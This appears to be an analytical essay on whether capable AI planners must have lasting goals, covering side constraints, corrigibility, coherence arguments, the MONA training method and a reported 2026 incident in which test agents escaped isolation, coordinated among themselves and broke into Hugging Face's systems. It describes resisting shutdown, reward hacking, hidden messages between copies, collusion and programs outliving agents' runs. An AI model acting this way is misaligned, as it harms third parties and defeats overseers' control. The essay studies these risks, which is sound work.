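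Behaving well in training to protect a goal makes sense only if good behavior would protect it. Carlsmith doubts that it always would. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts his brain whenever he stacks better or worse than expected. Even if he tries his hardest, he will probably come out loving good brickwork, and he may care less about giving the money away. Katja Grace suggested a related problem to Carlsmith. If a paperclip goal and a staple goal give an AI the same reason to behave well in training, nothing in the reward would stop training from changing the first into the second. An AI that foresaw this would have less reason to pretend.

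These doubts are greatest if an AI's goals are mixed up with its skills. Takeover stories often treat a mind's goals as separate from its ability to achieve them, so that training can improve the ability without changing the goals. Carlsmith thinks real networks may be messier. His example is an animal-rights activist who works on a factory farm to earn money for the cause. However hard the activist tries, he will probably do the job worse than someone who loves it, because his compassion will interfere. Carlsmith also suspects that treating AIs as expected-utility maximizers is one of the most likely ways for thinking about alignment to have gone wrong. So the strongest case for lasting goals doesn't rely on maximization, but it shows only that such goals could arise, not that planning makes them likely.

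### Which server failures need a lasting goal?

A goal's time horizon is separate from whether the goal survives a change of task. A company could tell an AI to keep its servers running for ten years. That goal has a long horizon, but it is still a task goal, and another AI with the same weights and a different prompt wouldn't share it.

| What the server AI does | The kind of goal required |
|---|---|
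| Disables the shutdown command on Saturday night | A task goal that lasts a weekend |
| Rents machines in secret to survive a planned replacement in year four | A task goal with a ten-year horizon |
| Leaves behind a program that keeps the servers on after Monday | A task goal, if the program helps with the weekend's uptime |
| Slants its advice when a different user asks whether to scrap the servers | A goal that persists across tasks |
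| Behaves well in training so that developers won't change what it wants | A goal that reaches beyond the training episode |

A ten-year task goal could lead to many of the dangers in the original argument, including hoarding resources and hiding from administrators. But people have more ways to deal with it than with a goal in the weights. They can read the prompt to see what the AI is trying to do, and ask a fresh copy, with no stake in the servers, to look for sabotage. The prompt wouldn't reveal a goal in the weights, and every copy asked to investigate might share it.

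A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argued that takeover doesn't require goals in the weights. Suppose a typing error in one prompt makes one copy of an AI want as many paperclips as possible. That copy breaks into other computers and gives many new copies the same faulty prompt, along with an update on its activities. Eventually it writes a new program that permanently wants paperclips. An AI that can hack might also make its episode last as long as it likes. The commenter conceded that deceptive alignment, as the post defines it, does require preferences that extend beyond the episode.

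This example shows that a task goal can end in disaster, and that a temporary agent can create a lasting one. But the faulty copy has to succeed from a single prompt, before anybody notices, and without help from copies doing other jobs. A deceptive model whose goal was in its weights could wait for years, and every user would be running another copy of it.

### Memory, long deployments and continual training

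In the table, each task starts fresh, but many businesses would rather have an AI that remembers earlier tasks. Suppose the server AI writes notes on Sunday evening for the copy that will take over next weekend, and one note says to argue against scrapping the servers. The next copy may treat the note as an instruction and pass it on. If so, the AI has a lasting goal that comes from its notes rather than from a user's prompt or its weights. Another commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* recommended preventing this by not letting an AI see its earlier thinking, giving it short jobs with results that people can check, and removing anything from its reference material that might contain hidden messages from earlier copies.

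Selection can spread such a note even if no AI plans to spread it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a provider's server AIs have this note in their memory. Each month, customers renew 90% of the AIs with the note and 80% of those without it, because an AI that argues for keeping the servers tends to keep its job. The provider replaces the ones it loses with copies of the ones that remain, including their memories. The ratio of AIs with the note to AIs without it then grows by a factor of 90/80 every month, and after n months it is

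(1/99) × 1.125^n.

After 40 months this is about 1.12, so slightly more than half of the AIs have the note. This assumes that the copies reproduce it faithfully and nobody deletes it. An administrator who reads the notes could end the process in an afternoon.

Something similar can happen to the weights if training continues after deployment. Carlsmith describes a training process in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and developers keep the agent that does best in the final game. Even if the developers think of each game as an episode, the process favors any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection is usually much weaker than gradient descent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes a future in which companies keep training AIs while they work in the economy, and AIs that seek influence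 gradually become more common. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that whether this ends in takeover depends on what motivated the AIs when companies first deployed them. If an AI's aims are subordinate to a standard of being helpful and harmless, the influence it seeks may be quite modest.

Companies may also create long-term goals on purpose. Training an AI on month-long projects gives it a direct incentive to care about the next month but not about anything later. Carlsmith still thinks this training would make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the AI would get used to thinking about distant results. For goals that take years, such as a company's future profits, there isn't time to run many complete episodes, so developers might instead reward actions today that they expect to lead to good results later. But a rater may be able to tell that a plan will probably make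 money in three years without being able to tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people. The AI could then learn a long-term goal that differs from the intended one in ways the raters missed.

Carlsmith points out that long-term work doesn't always need an AI with long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about the rating for its next suggestion could help them, as long as they can recognize a good suggestion and the AI can't take control of the ratings. He still expects people to train AIs with long-term goals, because demand for them is so high.

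*a dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* predicts that this demand will change where goals come from. One view in the dialogue is that fine-tuning current models mostly works like giving them a particular prompt, whereas reinforcement learning on long tasks will build coherent behavior into the weights. But an AI can coherently do whatever users ask without wanting the same outcome every time. Whether training creates a lasting goal seems to depend on what its tasks have in common. If a company trains an AI only on server maintenance, the same outcome earns reward in every episode, and a preference for keeping servers running could become part of the weights. A general-purpose assistant gets requests to start servers and requests to scrap them, so neither outcome earns reward consistently. The aims most likely to move from its prompts into its weights are those that help earn reward in almost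 every task, such as pleasing the raters or having more computing power.

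## Must a capable planner care only about outcomes, and without limit?

A planner with a lasting goal could still pursue it within limits. It might want some servers to stay online for years but refuse to lie about them, and it might stop asking for machines once it had enough. The maximizers in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples have no such limits. Defenders of the restated argument no longer assume a maximizer, but their conclusion may still depend on the planner lacking some of these limits.

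### Five features of a maximizer

The table lists five features that plan search doesn't require and compares them with three versions of the restated argument. In the plan version, the danger comes from successful plans; in the cognition version, from general problem-solving ability; and in the agent version, from agents that understand power.

| Feature | Which version needs it | What happens if a planner lacks it |
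|---|---|---|
| A complete ranking of outcomes | None | It can still take harmful steps toward a result that it clearly prefers |
| Concern for outcomes only | All three need something close to it | It can reject a plan because of what the plan involves, so the danger depends on how strong and how broad its limits are |
| No upper bound on how much it wants | Mainly the agent version, to explain why power-seeking grows until people lose control | A modest dislike of harmful steps may outweigh its goal |
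| Concern for the whole world | None, though the plan version needs actions that can affect the world | It ignores harm elsewhere, which is safe only if its actions are confined too |
| Always taking the best option found | None strictly, though the plan version needs strong selection | The danger depends on which plans it tends to propose |

The assumption that an agent has a complete ranking of outcomes matters least. Thornley's work on incomplete preferences showed that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, but those gaps make it safer only if they happen to cover things like shutdown.

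An upper bound matters more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the server AI values getting through the weekend at 1 and values nothing higher. Blocking the shutdown command would raise its chance of success from 97% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.029. If it also assigns a penalty of 0.05 to disabling an administrator's command, it will leave the command alone. Now suppose it values every running server at 1, with no upper bound, and blocking the command would give it a 1% chance of adding a thousand servers. The expected gain is 10, which is 200 times the penalty, so it will block the command. But an upper bound isn't enough by itself, because without the penalty a maximizer with the bounded goal would still block the command for the extra 0.029, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its count.

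Caring about only a small part of the world can even make a planner more dangerous. An AI that cares only about the servers in one building might want control of the local power grid to protect them, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid causing a blackout in the rest of the city. If a planner with such a narrow goal is safe, that is because, like the chess program, it is limited in what it can do.

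A planner that doesn't always take the best option, such as the quantilizer, gets some protection from its base distribution, but that protection weakens as tasks get harder. The remaining question is whether a capable planner must care only about outcomes. All three versions need a planner's interest in results to override any side constraint, which is a limit on which actions are acceptable regardless of their results. Most of the dispute is about whether capable planners could have side constraints that hold.

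### The book of regulations

In a 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that something like deontology, the ethical view that actions should be judged by whether they follow rules, is a fairly natural way for minds to work. Yudkowsky replied that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be much more efficient than they are.

Yudkowsky argues that even a simple goal can require complicated behavior, because the right action depends on many details of the situation. A system that observes those details and searches for an action can handle them as they come up. For a book of regulations to work as well, it would need a vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", all written in advance. Just 30 yes-or-no observations about the servers allow 2^30 possible situations, or more than a billion, and the four-word instruction "keep the servers online"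 covers them all. He thought people write regulations anyway because they don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly about a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and hand over the rules.

Ngo agreed with all this and admitted his first claim had been far too general. He had meant only that high-level goals about outcomes didn't seem clearly more natural than high-level rules about how to act.

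Yudkowsky's argument is convincing against rules that replace planning, but under a side constraint the AI still searches for plans and then rejects some of them. A constraint like "don't disable the shutdown command" takes only one line. A long list of rules becomes necessary only if the AI looks for other ways to get the same result. It might change the administrator's password, move the servers' work elsewhere, or invent an emergency that keeps him away from his desk. Each of these needs its own rule unless the AI understands the general idea of leaving people in control and cares about it.

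Jaan Tallinn, who followed the conversation and has funded much work on AI risk, gave a different reason for rules, which he thought were more about coordination than optimization. Agents that follow rules are easier to reason about and therefore easier to trust, and people willingly accept some loss of competence in return. If he is right, customers may want AI systems, like accountants, to have side constraints because this makes them easier to trust.

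### Obedience and paperclips

Ngo gave obedience as an example of a high-level rule. He thought a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as it could have paperclips. If developers rewarded obedience across a lot of data, he expected the resulting constraint to be about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong would be a good starting point.

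Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize genetic fitness. People have no such instinct, although natural selection rewarded nothing else. Yudkowsky argued that optimizing hard for one thing produces a mind that wants whatever was correlated with it in the training environment. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't have wanted genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

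Carlsmith develops this answer in an essay that reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and discusses how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. Today's models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before developers start shaping their behavior. A model can understand a concept without caring about it, but developers can at least train it toward a concept it already has.

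The genetic fitness comparison also doesn't favor paperclips over obedience, since an AI trained to make paperclips might equally come to want something that only accompanied them. Yudkowsky said he had separate structural reasons to think paperclips would be much easier to train than obedience, even if we could give an AI simple desires perfectly. The first was the book of regulations, and he put off the rest because explaining them would mean explaining what underlies general competence.

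Obedience is a relation between what people tell an AI and what it then does, whereas the number of paperclips is a fact about how the world ends up. If we turned obedience into an outcome by training the AI to want as many obeyed orders as possible, it would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, so that it could obey more orders later, and to persuade people to give it easy ones. Obedience is safe only as a limit on what the AI does now, and the standard picture of a maximizer leaves out preferences of this kind.

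### Preferences about how things happen

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that much of the trouble comes from assuming that AI will care only about how the world is after a plan is finished, especially long after. He illustrates the alternative with Yudkowsky's example of a customer who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another. The customer isn't wasting money if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

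Byrnes wants to explain how an AI could be corrigible. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, doesn't disable the switch, and repairs the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. Researchers had tried for years to write a utility function that would produce this behavior. An AI that wants whatever future its overseer wants might still resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn those wishes exactly, and then carry them out.

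Byrnes sketches a paperclip maker that scores every plan on how well it fits each of two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. The second idea can't be reduced to a ranking of final states, because it requires humans to be in control throughout. An AI that only wanted humans to *end up* in control could overpower them now and give power back later. Byrnes thinks an AI could learn such ideas much as people learn what "going to the football game" means, which includes what happens on the way and during the game as well as the result.

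The safety of this design depends on how it combines the scores, which Byrnes leaves open. If the AI averages two scores that each run from 0 to 1, a plan with 1.0 for paperclips and 0.3 for human control gets 0.65. It beats a plan with 0.5 for paperclips and 0.7 for human control, which gets 0.6. If the AI instead rejects every plan that scores below 0.6 for human control, it rejects the first plan, however many paperclips that plan would make.

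Planning is consequentialist, but that doesn't show that a planner cares only about outcomes. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky compared asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist to asking for water that isn't wet, since any plan is a path toward some result. He was right about plans, but Byrnes's paperclip maker also selects plans by their results and still cares about what happens along the way.

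One commenter objected that whether people can switch an AI off depends on what *would* happen if they wanted to. An AI that merely prefers histories in which it shuts down whenever the switch is pressed could satisfy this preference by ensuring that nobody ever presses it. Byrnes replied that histories in which the AI manipulates people would also score badly. This answers the objection only if the AI's idea of manipulation covers everything we would object to.

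A later critic, in comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, called the proposal too abstract. He thought Byrnes should build a toy world and express "the humans will remain in control" mathematically. He said MIRI had made much more concrete attempts and failed. Another reader had pointed out that MIRI's papers already allowed utility to depend on whole histories. Byrnes answered that he was only rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed. He said nobody knows how to formalize fuzzy learned ideas of this kind, and added that he had become somewhat more skeptical of the approach. The proposal therefore shows that a capable planner could care about more than outcomes, but it gives little help with building one.

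### A trader that refuses illegal trades

Even a strict utility maximizer can have side constraints. One LessWrong writer describes a trading AI that starts from a reference trader, which cares only about profit. Let s be the state of the market and a the action that the new AI takes:

- If the reference trader would make a legal trade in s, then U(a, s) = 1 when a copies that trade, and 0 otherwise.
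- If the reference trader would make an illegal trade in s, then U(a, s) = 1 when a is to make no trade, and 0 otherwise.

The AI that maximizes U ranks all its options and always takes the best one, but it never makes an illegal trade, however profitable. U is constructed much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, but this AI does useful work because the reference trader has already searched for profitable trades.

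The example refutes the step from "maximizes utility" to "cares only about outcomes", but the design has practical drawbacks. Developers first have to build the reference trader, which has no constraints and might be dangerous before anyone copies it. Training a second AI to imitate the first could roughly double the expense. Developers also learn about profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. And the rule applies to one trade at a time, so it could allow a series of trades that each look legal but together manipulate the market.

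### Would pressure toward coherence remove the limits?

Even if developers can build side constraints into an AI, the AI might lose them as it becomes more capable. The best-known reason to expect this is that AIs face pressure to become coherent. Shah showed that any behavior fits some utility function, but Grace replied in 2021 that an AI has particular preferences, and these can conflict even when its behavior looks coherent.

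She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, these trades have left the user worse off on both counts, though an observer could invent some other preference that makes them sensible.

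According to Grace, an assistant with conflicting preferences may have a reason to correct them, its developers may have one too, and less wasteful competitors may replace it. She expects the corrected version to resemble the old one with fewer conflicts. For example, a creature unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The corrected assistant would also usually pursue its aims more forcefully, because it would waste less.

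She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts likewise concludes only that some pressure exists, and only on a system that is already somewhat goal-directed.

An AI can become more coherent without losing its side constraints. Suppose an AI wants to make money but won't lie. It can consistently rank every honest loss above every dishonest gain, so coherence gives it no reason to start lying. But if developers and competitors reward profit and can't see the lies, they will favor AIs that lie, whether or not those AIs are more coherent.

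Carlsmith adds that an agent can refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent with a fixed aim of minimizing its lies would not do this. But the agent's preferences can still be consistent at any one moment, and he doubts that the coherence theorems rule out preferences that change over time. He also points out that people who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from making themselves immune to money pumps, so a small risk of exploitation may put little pressure on an AI to become more coherent.

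Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more doubtful about where the pressure leads. She describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences still run in a circle, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now values bananas the same as pears. She suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but isn't sure.

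She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward a goal without being utility maximizers. They range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also opens the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Weak pseudo-agents, which are near the thermostat end, make a result more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. One might tidy a house using an enormous number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would have no tendency to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes led it to redesign itself.

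Grace argues that the market might favor AI that plans toward goals but isn't a strong maximizer. A company gains from an AI that can work out for itself how to reach a goal. But if strong maximizers tend to do terrible things whenever someone specifies their goal slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller disasters that customers notice and dislike. Companies would then stop well short of building a maximizer, though perhaps not as far short as would be best for everyone, since some of the harm falls on other people.

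Yudkowsky's objection about regulations applies directly to her tidying machine, which more or less follows a book of rules. It may manage a house, but it will probably fail at tasks where nobody has worked out the responses in advance. Weak pseudo-agents are therefore good evidence that much useful work doesn't need a maximizer, but we can't infer much from them about the hard tasks in the restated argument.

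### Would an AI reason its constraints away?

A capable AI might also decide that its side constraints aren't part of what it really wants. People do something similar when they resent having to ask for permission. But people want to keep some of their limits. For example, someone who wants to be kind to their partner might refuse a pill that removed this desire, even if taking it would make their career easier.

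Byrnes gives the same answer for his paperclip maker. The AI would reject a plan to remove its concern for human control, or to build a successor without that concern, because the plan would score terribly on human control. He admits that the AI might still lose the concern by accident.

The later critic saw another danger in letting an AI with a rough idea of corrigibility work out a better one. The AI would have to think at length about how the new idea might fail, and those thoughts could undermine the old idea too. He conceded that the process might instead correct itself. Nobody in the exchange could tell which was more likely, so the argument that reflection removes constraints seems no stronger than the argument that it keeps them.

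### Strong enough and broad enough

Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, so he doesn't rely on removing every reason to seek power. He wants AIs that check whether an action follows their instructions and refuse if it doesn't. If the instruction is to make money over ten years, the AI plans for ten years because the instruction requires it. It doesn't try to maximize how much it obeys over its lifetime, so the prospect of obeying more orders later gives it no reason to resist an order to shut down.

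He describes an AI's choice with four quantities: how satisfied it is with the best acceptable option, how much it wants what power would bring, how averse it is to the steps needed to get power, and how much it fears failing. A rough inequality puts these together. The AI breaks its limits if

p × G > I + (1 − p) × F,

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain compared with the best acceptable option, I is its aversion to the steps involved, and F is the cost of failure. With G = 10, I = 5 and F = 20, an AI with a 90% chance of success goes ahead, because 9 is more than 7. At 50% it doesn't, because 5 is less than 15.

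Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting a little more isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. In the inequality, a very small G leads to takeover only if success is nearly certain and the AI has almost no aversion to the steps. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that it would lose nothing by taking over.

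But Carlsmith takes two problems with side constraints seriously. The first is how much weight the AI should give them. If the weight is too low, the AI will lie when enough is at stake. If it is too high, the AI will avoid even small risks of breaking a rule and no longer be useful. Carlsmith therefore expects a finite weight to work better than an absolute ban.

The second problem is that the AI may find a harmful route that its constraints don't cover. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Suppose, for illustration, that training has an independent 1% chance of failing to cover each route to power. With 20 workable routes, the chance that at least one is uncovered is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 500 routes, it is more than 99%. An AI that understands a general idea like "don't take power from people" would do better, because the idea covers many routes at once.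 Carlsmith also wants to reduce the number of routes by placing external limits on what an AI can reach and do. This is one reason he is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about superintelligent ones.

He then asks whether side constraints have to be exactly right. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. If an AI tries to fill the universe with whatever it values, a small error in its values can be disastrous, because it searches for the most extreme example. A constraint works more like a cat classifier, which can be fooled by images that no person would mistake but still recognizes nearly every ordinary cat, including cats unlike those in its training pictures. The AI only has to recognize and reject dishonest actions, not find the most honest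 action possible.

This is a strong reply to the view that anything short of perfect values leads to disaster. It is weaker when the AI also has a goal that its constraint obstructs. A search for the most profitable plan that passes an honesty test will favor plans that the test wrongly passes, even though the search isn't maximizing the test's result. Turner's actor similarly finds the plans that its grader overrates. Carlsmith recognizes this tension, and although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls relying on powerful AIs with strange motives extremely dangerous. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

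### Amodei and his critics

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a related criticism in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says they tacitly assume that an AI will pursue one narrow, coherent goal and care only about results. Anthropic's researchers had found that their models were much more psychologically complicated than that. Amodei still considers power-seeking a real risk, but he doesn't think it is inevitable.

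A critic on LessWrong replied that the argument had never been about current models. He regarded power-seeking as a general fact about how things get done, since power also helps with many goals in markets, games and computer security. He argued that an AI with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for what people want from it. And if someone does build a powerful AI without the tendency, somebody else can build a stronger one that has it.

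Another participant defended Amodei with the example of a programming AI. The AI may recognize that taking over the world would slightly raise the chance of finishing some software, but still just write the software. He distinguished two ways such an AI could think. A consequentialist reasoner asks which actions make it most likely that the software gets written, and takeover is one of the answers. An AI with "shaped" cognition has learned to do the things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for takeover without feeling moved by it, just as a person can accept that an argument is sound and not act on it.

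People evidently act both from habit and by explicit planning. Experts often see the right move at once because practice has shaped them, and novices who try to reason everything out make more mistakes. But reaching the Moon took planning. The critic thought examples of ordinary expertise were irrelevant and that people should study fierce competition, where there are few limits on time or resources and a few competitors win by enormous margins.

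The programming AI seems to be a counterexample to the claim that no AI could be useful without seeking power. The critic's point about competition survives, but it shifts the question from what a capable planner must be like to whether somebody will build one without constraints and whether that AI would win. Whether it would win depends on how much the constraints reduce an AI's performance and how well other people and AIs can defend themselves. The same point applies to Byrnes, who accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips would make more of them than one that also cares about human control.

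### What it costs to stop training on outcomes

A training method called MONA gives some idea of this cost. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shah, tested it in 2025. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an AI can learn to take a step that earns nothing now because it makes a larger reward possible later. If r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards, the two methods train an action at time t on these quantities:

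- Ordinary training: r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …
- MONA: r(t) + the overseer's approval of the action at time t

The overseer can think far ahead when deciding what to approve. The AI learns from that judgment and is not rewarded for how things later turn out.

The researchers compared the methods on three kinds of task, each with a trick that took more than one step:

- A language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests.
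- A language model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the summaries. The rewards reflected biased past decisions, and ordinary training taught the model to hide clues about nationality in its summaries.
- A simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box so that it could collect rewards for pushing in more.

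The agents trained with MONA didn't learn these tricks, even though the method doesn't require anyone to detect them. Blocking the camera, for example, earns no immediate reward, an overseer who sees no purpose in it has no reason to approve it, and later rewards don't reinforce it. The result supports the view that an agent can plan for a task without being trained on final outcomes.

MONA doesn't prevent a trick that works in a single step, and a model could still learn to win approval for bad actions. The overseer also has to judge each step, which takes more work than checking the final result. The largest drawback is that the AI can't learn a good long plan from the plan's success if the overseer doesn't see the point of the early steps. A chess program trained this way would learn a good queen sacrifice only if its overseer could tell it was promising.

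A company therefore loses more by giving up outcome-only training when the task is harder. An experienced administrator can judge nearly everything the server AI might do over a weekend, so a company would lose little by training it on his approval. But nobody knows what a good early step toward whole-brain emulation looks like, so a company that wanted it would have much more reason to train the AI on the outcome and let it find the steps.

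## What do the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 show about planning without lasting goals?

An AI can do serious harm to pursue a goal that ends with its task, as the server AI does when it disables the shutdown command to get through one weekend. Finding such harm in real systems therefore doesn't show whether they also have lasting goals. To learn that, we need to see behavior that their tasks wouldn't explain.

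In an unusually well-documented case from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two studies give less direct evidence. One measures how much models' errors vary between attempts, and the other measures how consistent the models' stated preferences are.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| | If the AI has only task goals | If the AI has a lasting goal |
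|---|---|---|
| Across contexts | Harmful steps serve whatever the current task requires, so they change direction when the task changes | The AI favors the same outcome in unrelated tasks, even when this makes its work worse |
| Over a long run | It keeps finding ways around obstacles to the task's result, and drops any step that stops helping | It also spends effort on something the task doesn't need, especially when nobody is likely to notice |
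| After the task ends | It does nothing more, though programs it started earlier may keep running | It arranges for its aim to continue, for example by leaving notes or hidden access for later copies |

The server AI might disable the shutdown command on Saturday night under either hypothesis. If this is equally likely under both, seeing it happen shouldn't change our view of which is true. We would learn much more by watching the same AI advise another user a month later about scrapping the servers.

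Training could also produce something in between, a habit that appears in every task but serves a different outcome each time. A taxi driver who speeds on every trip has a lasting, dangerous habit, but she doesn't prefer any particular destination. To tell a habit from a lasting goal, we have to look at what the behavior achieves as well as how often it occurs.

Good behavior is weak evidence against a lasting goal, because a deceptive AI would also behave well whenever it expected people to catch it.

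### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages.

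Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra also wrote the story about the model called Alex. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

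The agents' reasons for attacking had to do with the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how the grading worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one:

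- 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other attempts.
- 66 wanted shared equipment or login details more generally.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The main motive was labeled as understanding the grader for about 60 of them and as finding solutions or records for about 30, though the investigators had no time to check these labels closely. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the agents were trying to pass their test. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate had a similar impression, that the agent hadn't been trying to break things.

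OpenAI ran no check on how the agents had obtained their flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they had calculated. A plan search selects plans by their *predicted* results. Because the agents wrongly expected a grader to make this check, hundreds of them attacked another company for no benefit even to themselves.

### Does the attack support the plan version?

In the plan version of the restated argument, harmful plans become likely when harmless ones almost never succeed. ExploitGym comes close to a natural experiment on this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in any attempt, which is 22% of them. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were from this unsolved group. So an unsolved task was about

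(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. Agents that could pass honestly mostly did no harm of this kind, while agents that couldn't pass went looking for other ways. Part of the difference may be due to time, since an agent that solves its task quickly has less opportunity to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

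But an agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible. Difficulty explains why the successful plans involved cheating, but not why the agents kept looking for a plan that would succeed. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and it had trained the internal research model to be highly persistent. It had also asked the agents to hack something, which made them much more likely to consider hacking than they would be in most jobs. The attack therefore supports the plan version's claim about which plans succeed, but the agents' training and instructions explain much of their other behavior.

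Side constraints also had some effect. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the second agent dropped the idea. But of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their constraints were too weak to stop most of them, and too narrow, since they ruled out an email but permitted a break-in.

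In July, as Fortune reported, OpenAI described the models in the attack as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents pursued a passing grade while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit the flaw. Here, a task goal means the aim the agent actually adopts for the task, which may differ from the one its developers had in mind.

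### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The hardest behavior to explain by task goals is that some agents risked failing their own tests to help others. The agents on the board needed information about the grader that an agent could collect only at the end of its run. Some agents set up programs to report back after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running. One of these agents reasoned that it would never see the result and that setting up the program would be altruistic. Others ran experiments that could permanently disable their own runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early for one of these experiments, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

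These agents acted for an aim that would outlast their own tasks. This seems to fit the table's lasting-goal column, but there are three reasons to be cautious about that reading.

Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had seen their flag by an illegitimate route and believed the grader would disqualify them for it. The agent with the large budget argued that its utility was probably near zero already. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs still had a good chance of success. It prepared a program for itself, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it might have spoiled its result.

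The agents may also have treated the requests as instructions, and so as part of their task. They received assignments from each other through the board, sometimes with a lot of pressure, and a task goal can come from the situation as well as the prompt. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings.

Finally, the agents' aim was still narrow. It was for other agents in the same evaluation to pass the same kind of test, which would be over within a few days. It would be better evidence of a lasting preference for helping copies if the agents kept helping them in unrelated jobs, where they shared no problem and helping set back their own work.

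The attack also slowed when it stopped looking useful. One of the busiest coordinators had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs in the test. When agents found no sign of this, the coordinator seemed to lose interest. An AI that wanted access to other companies' computers for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. This is only weak evidence, because the record ends soon afterward and the coordinator may have run out of budget.

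### Habits from training

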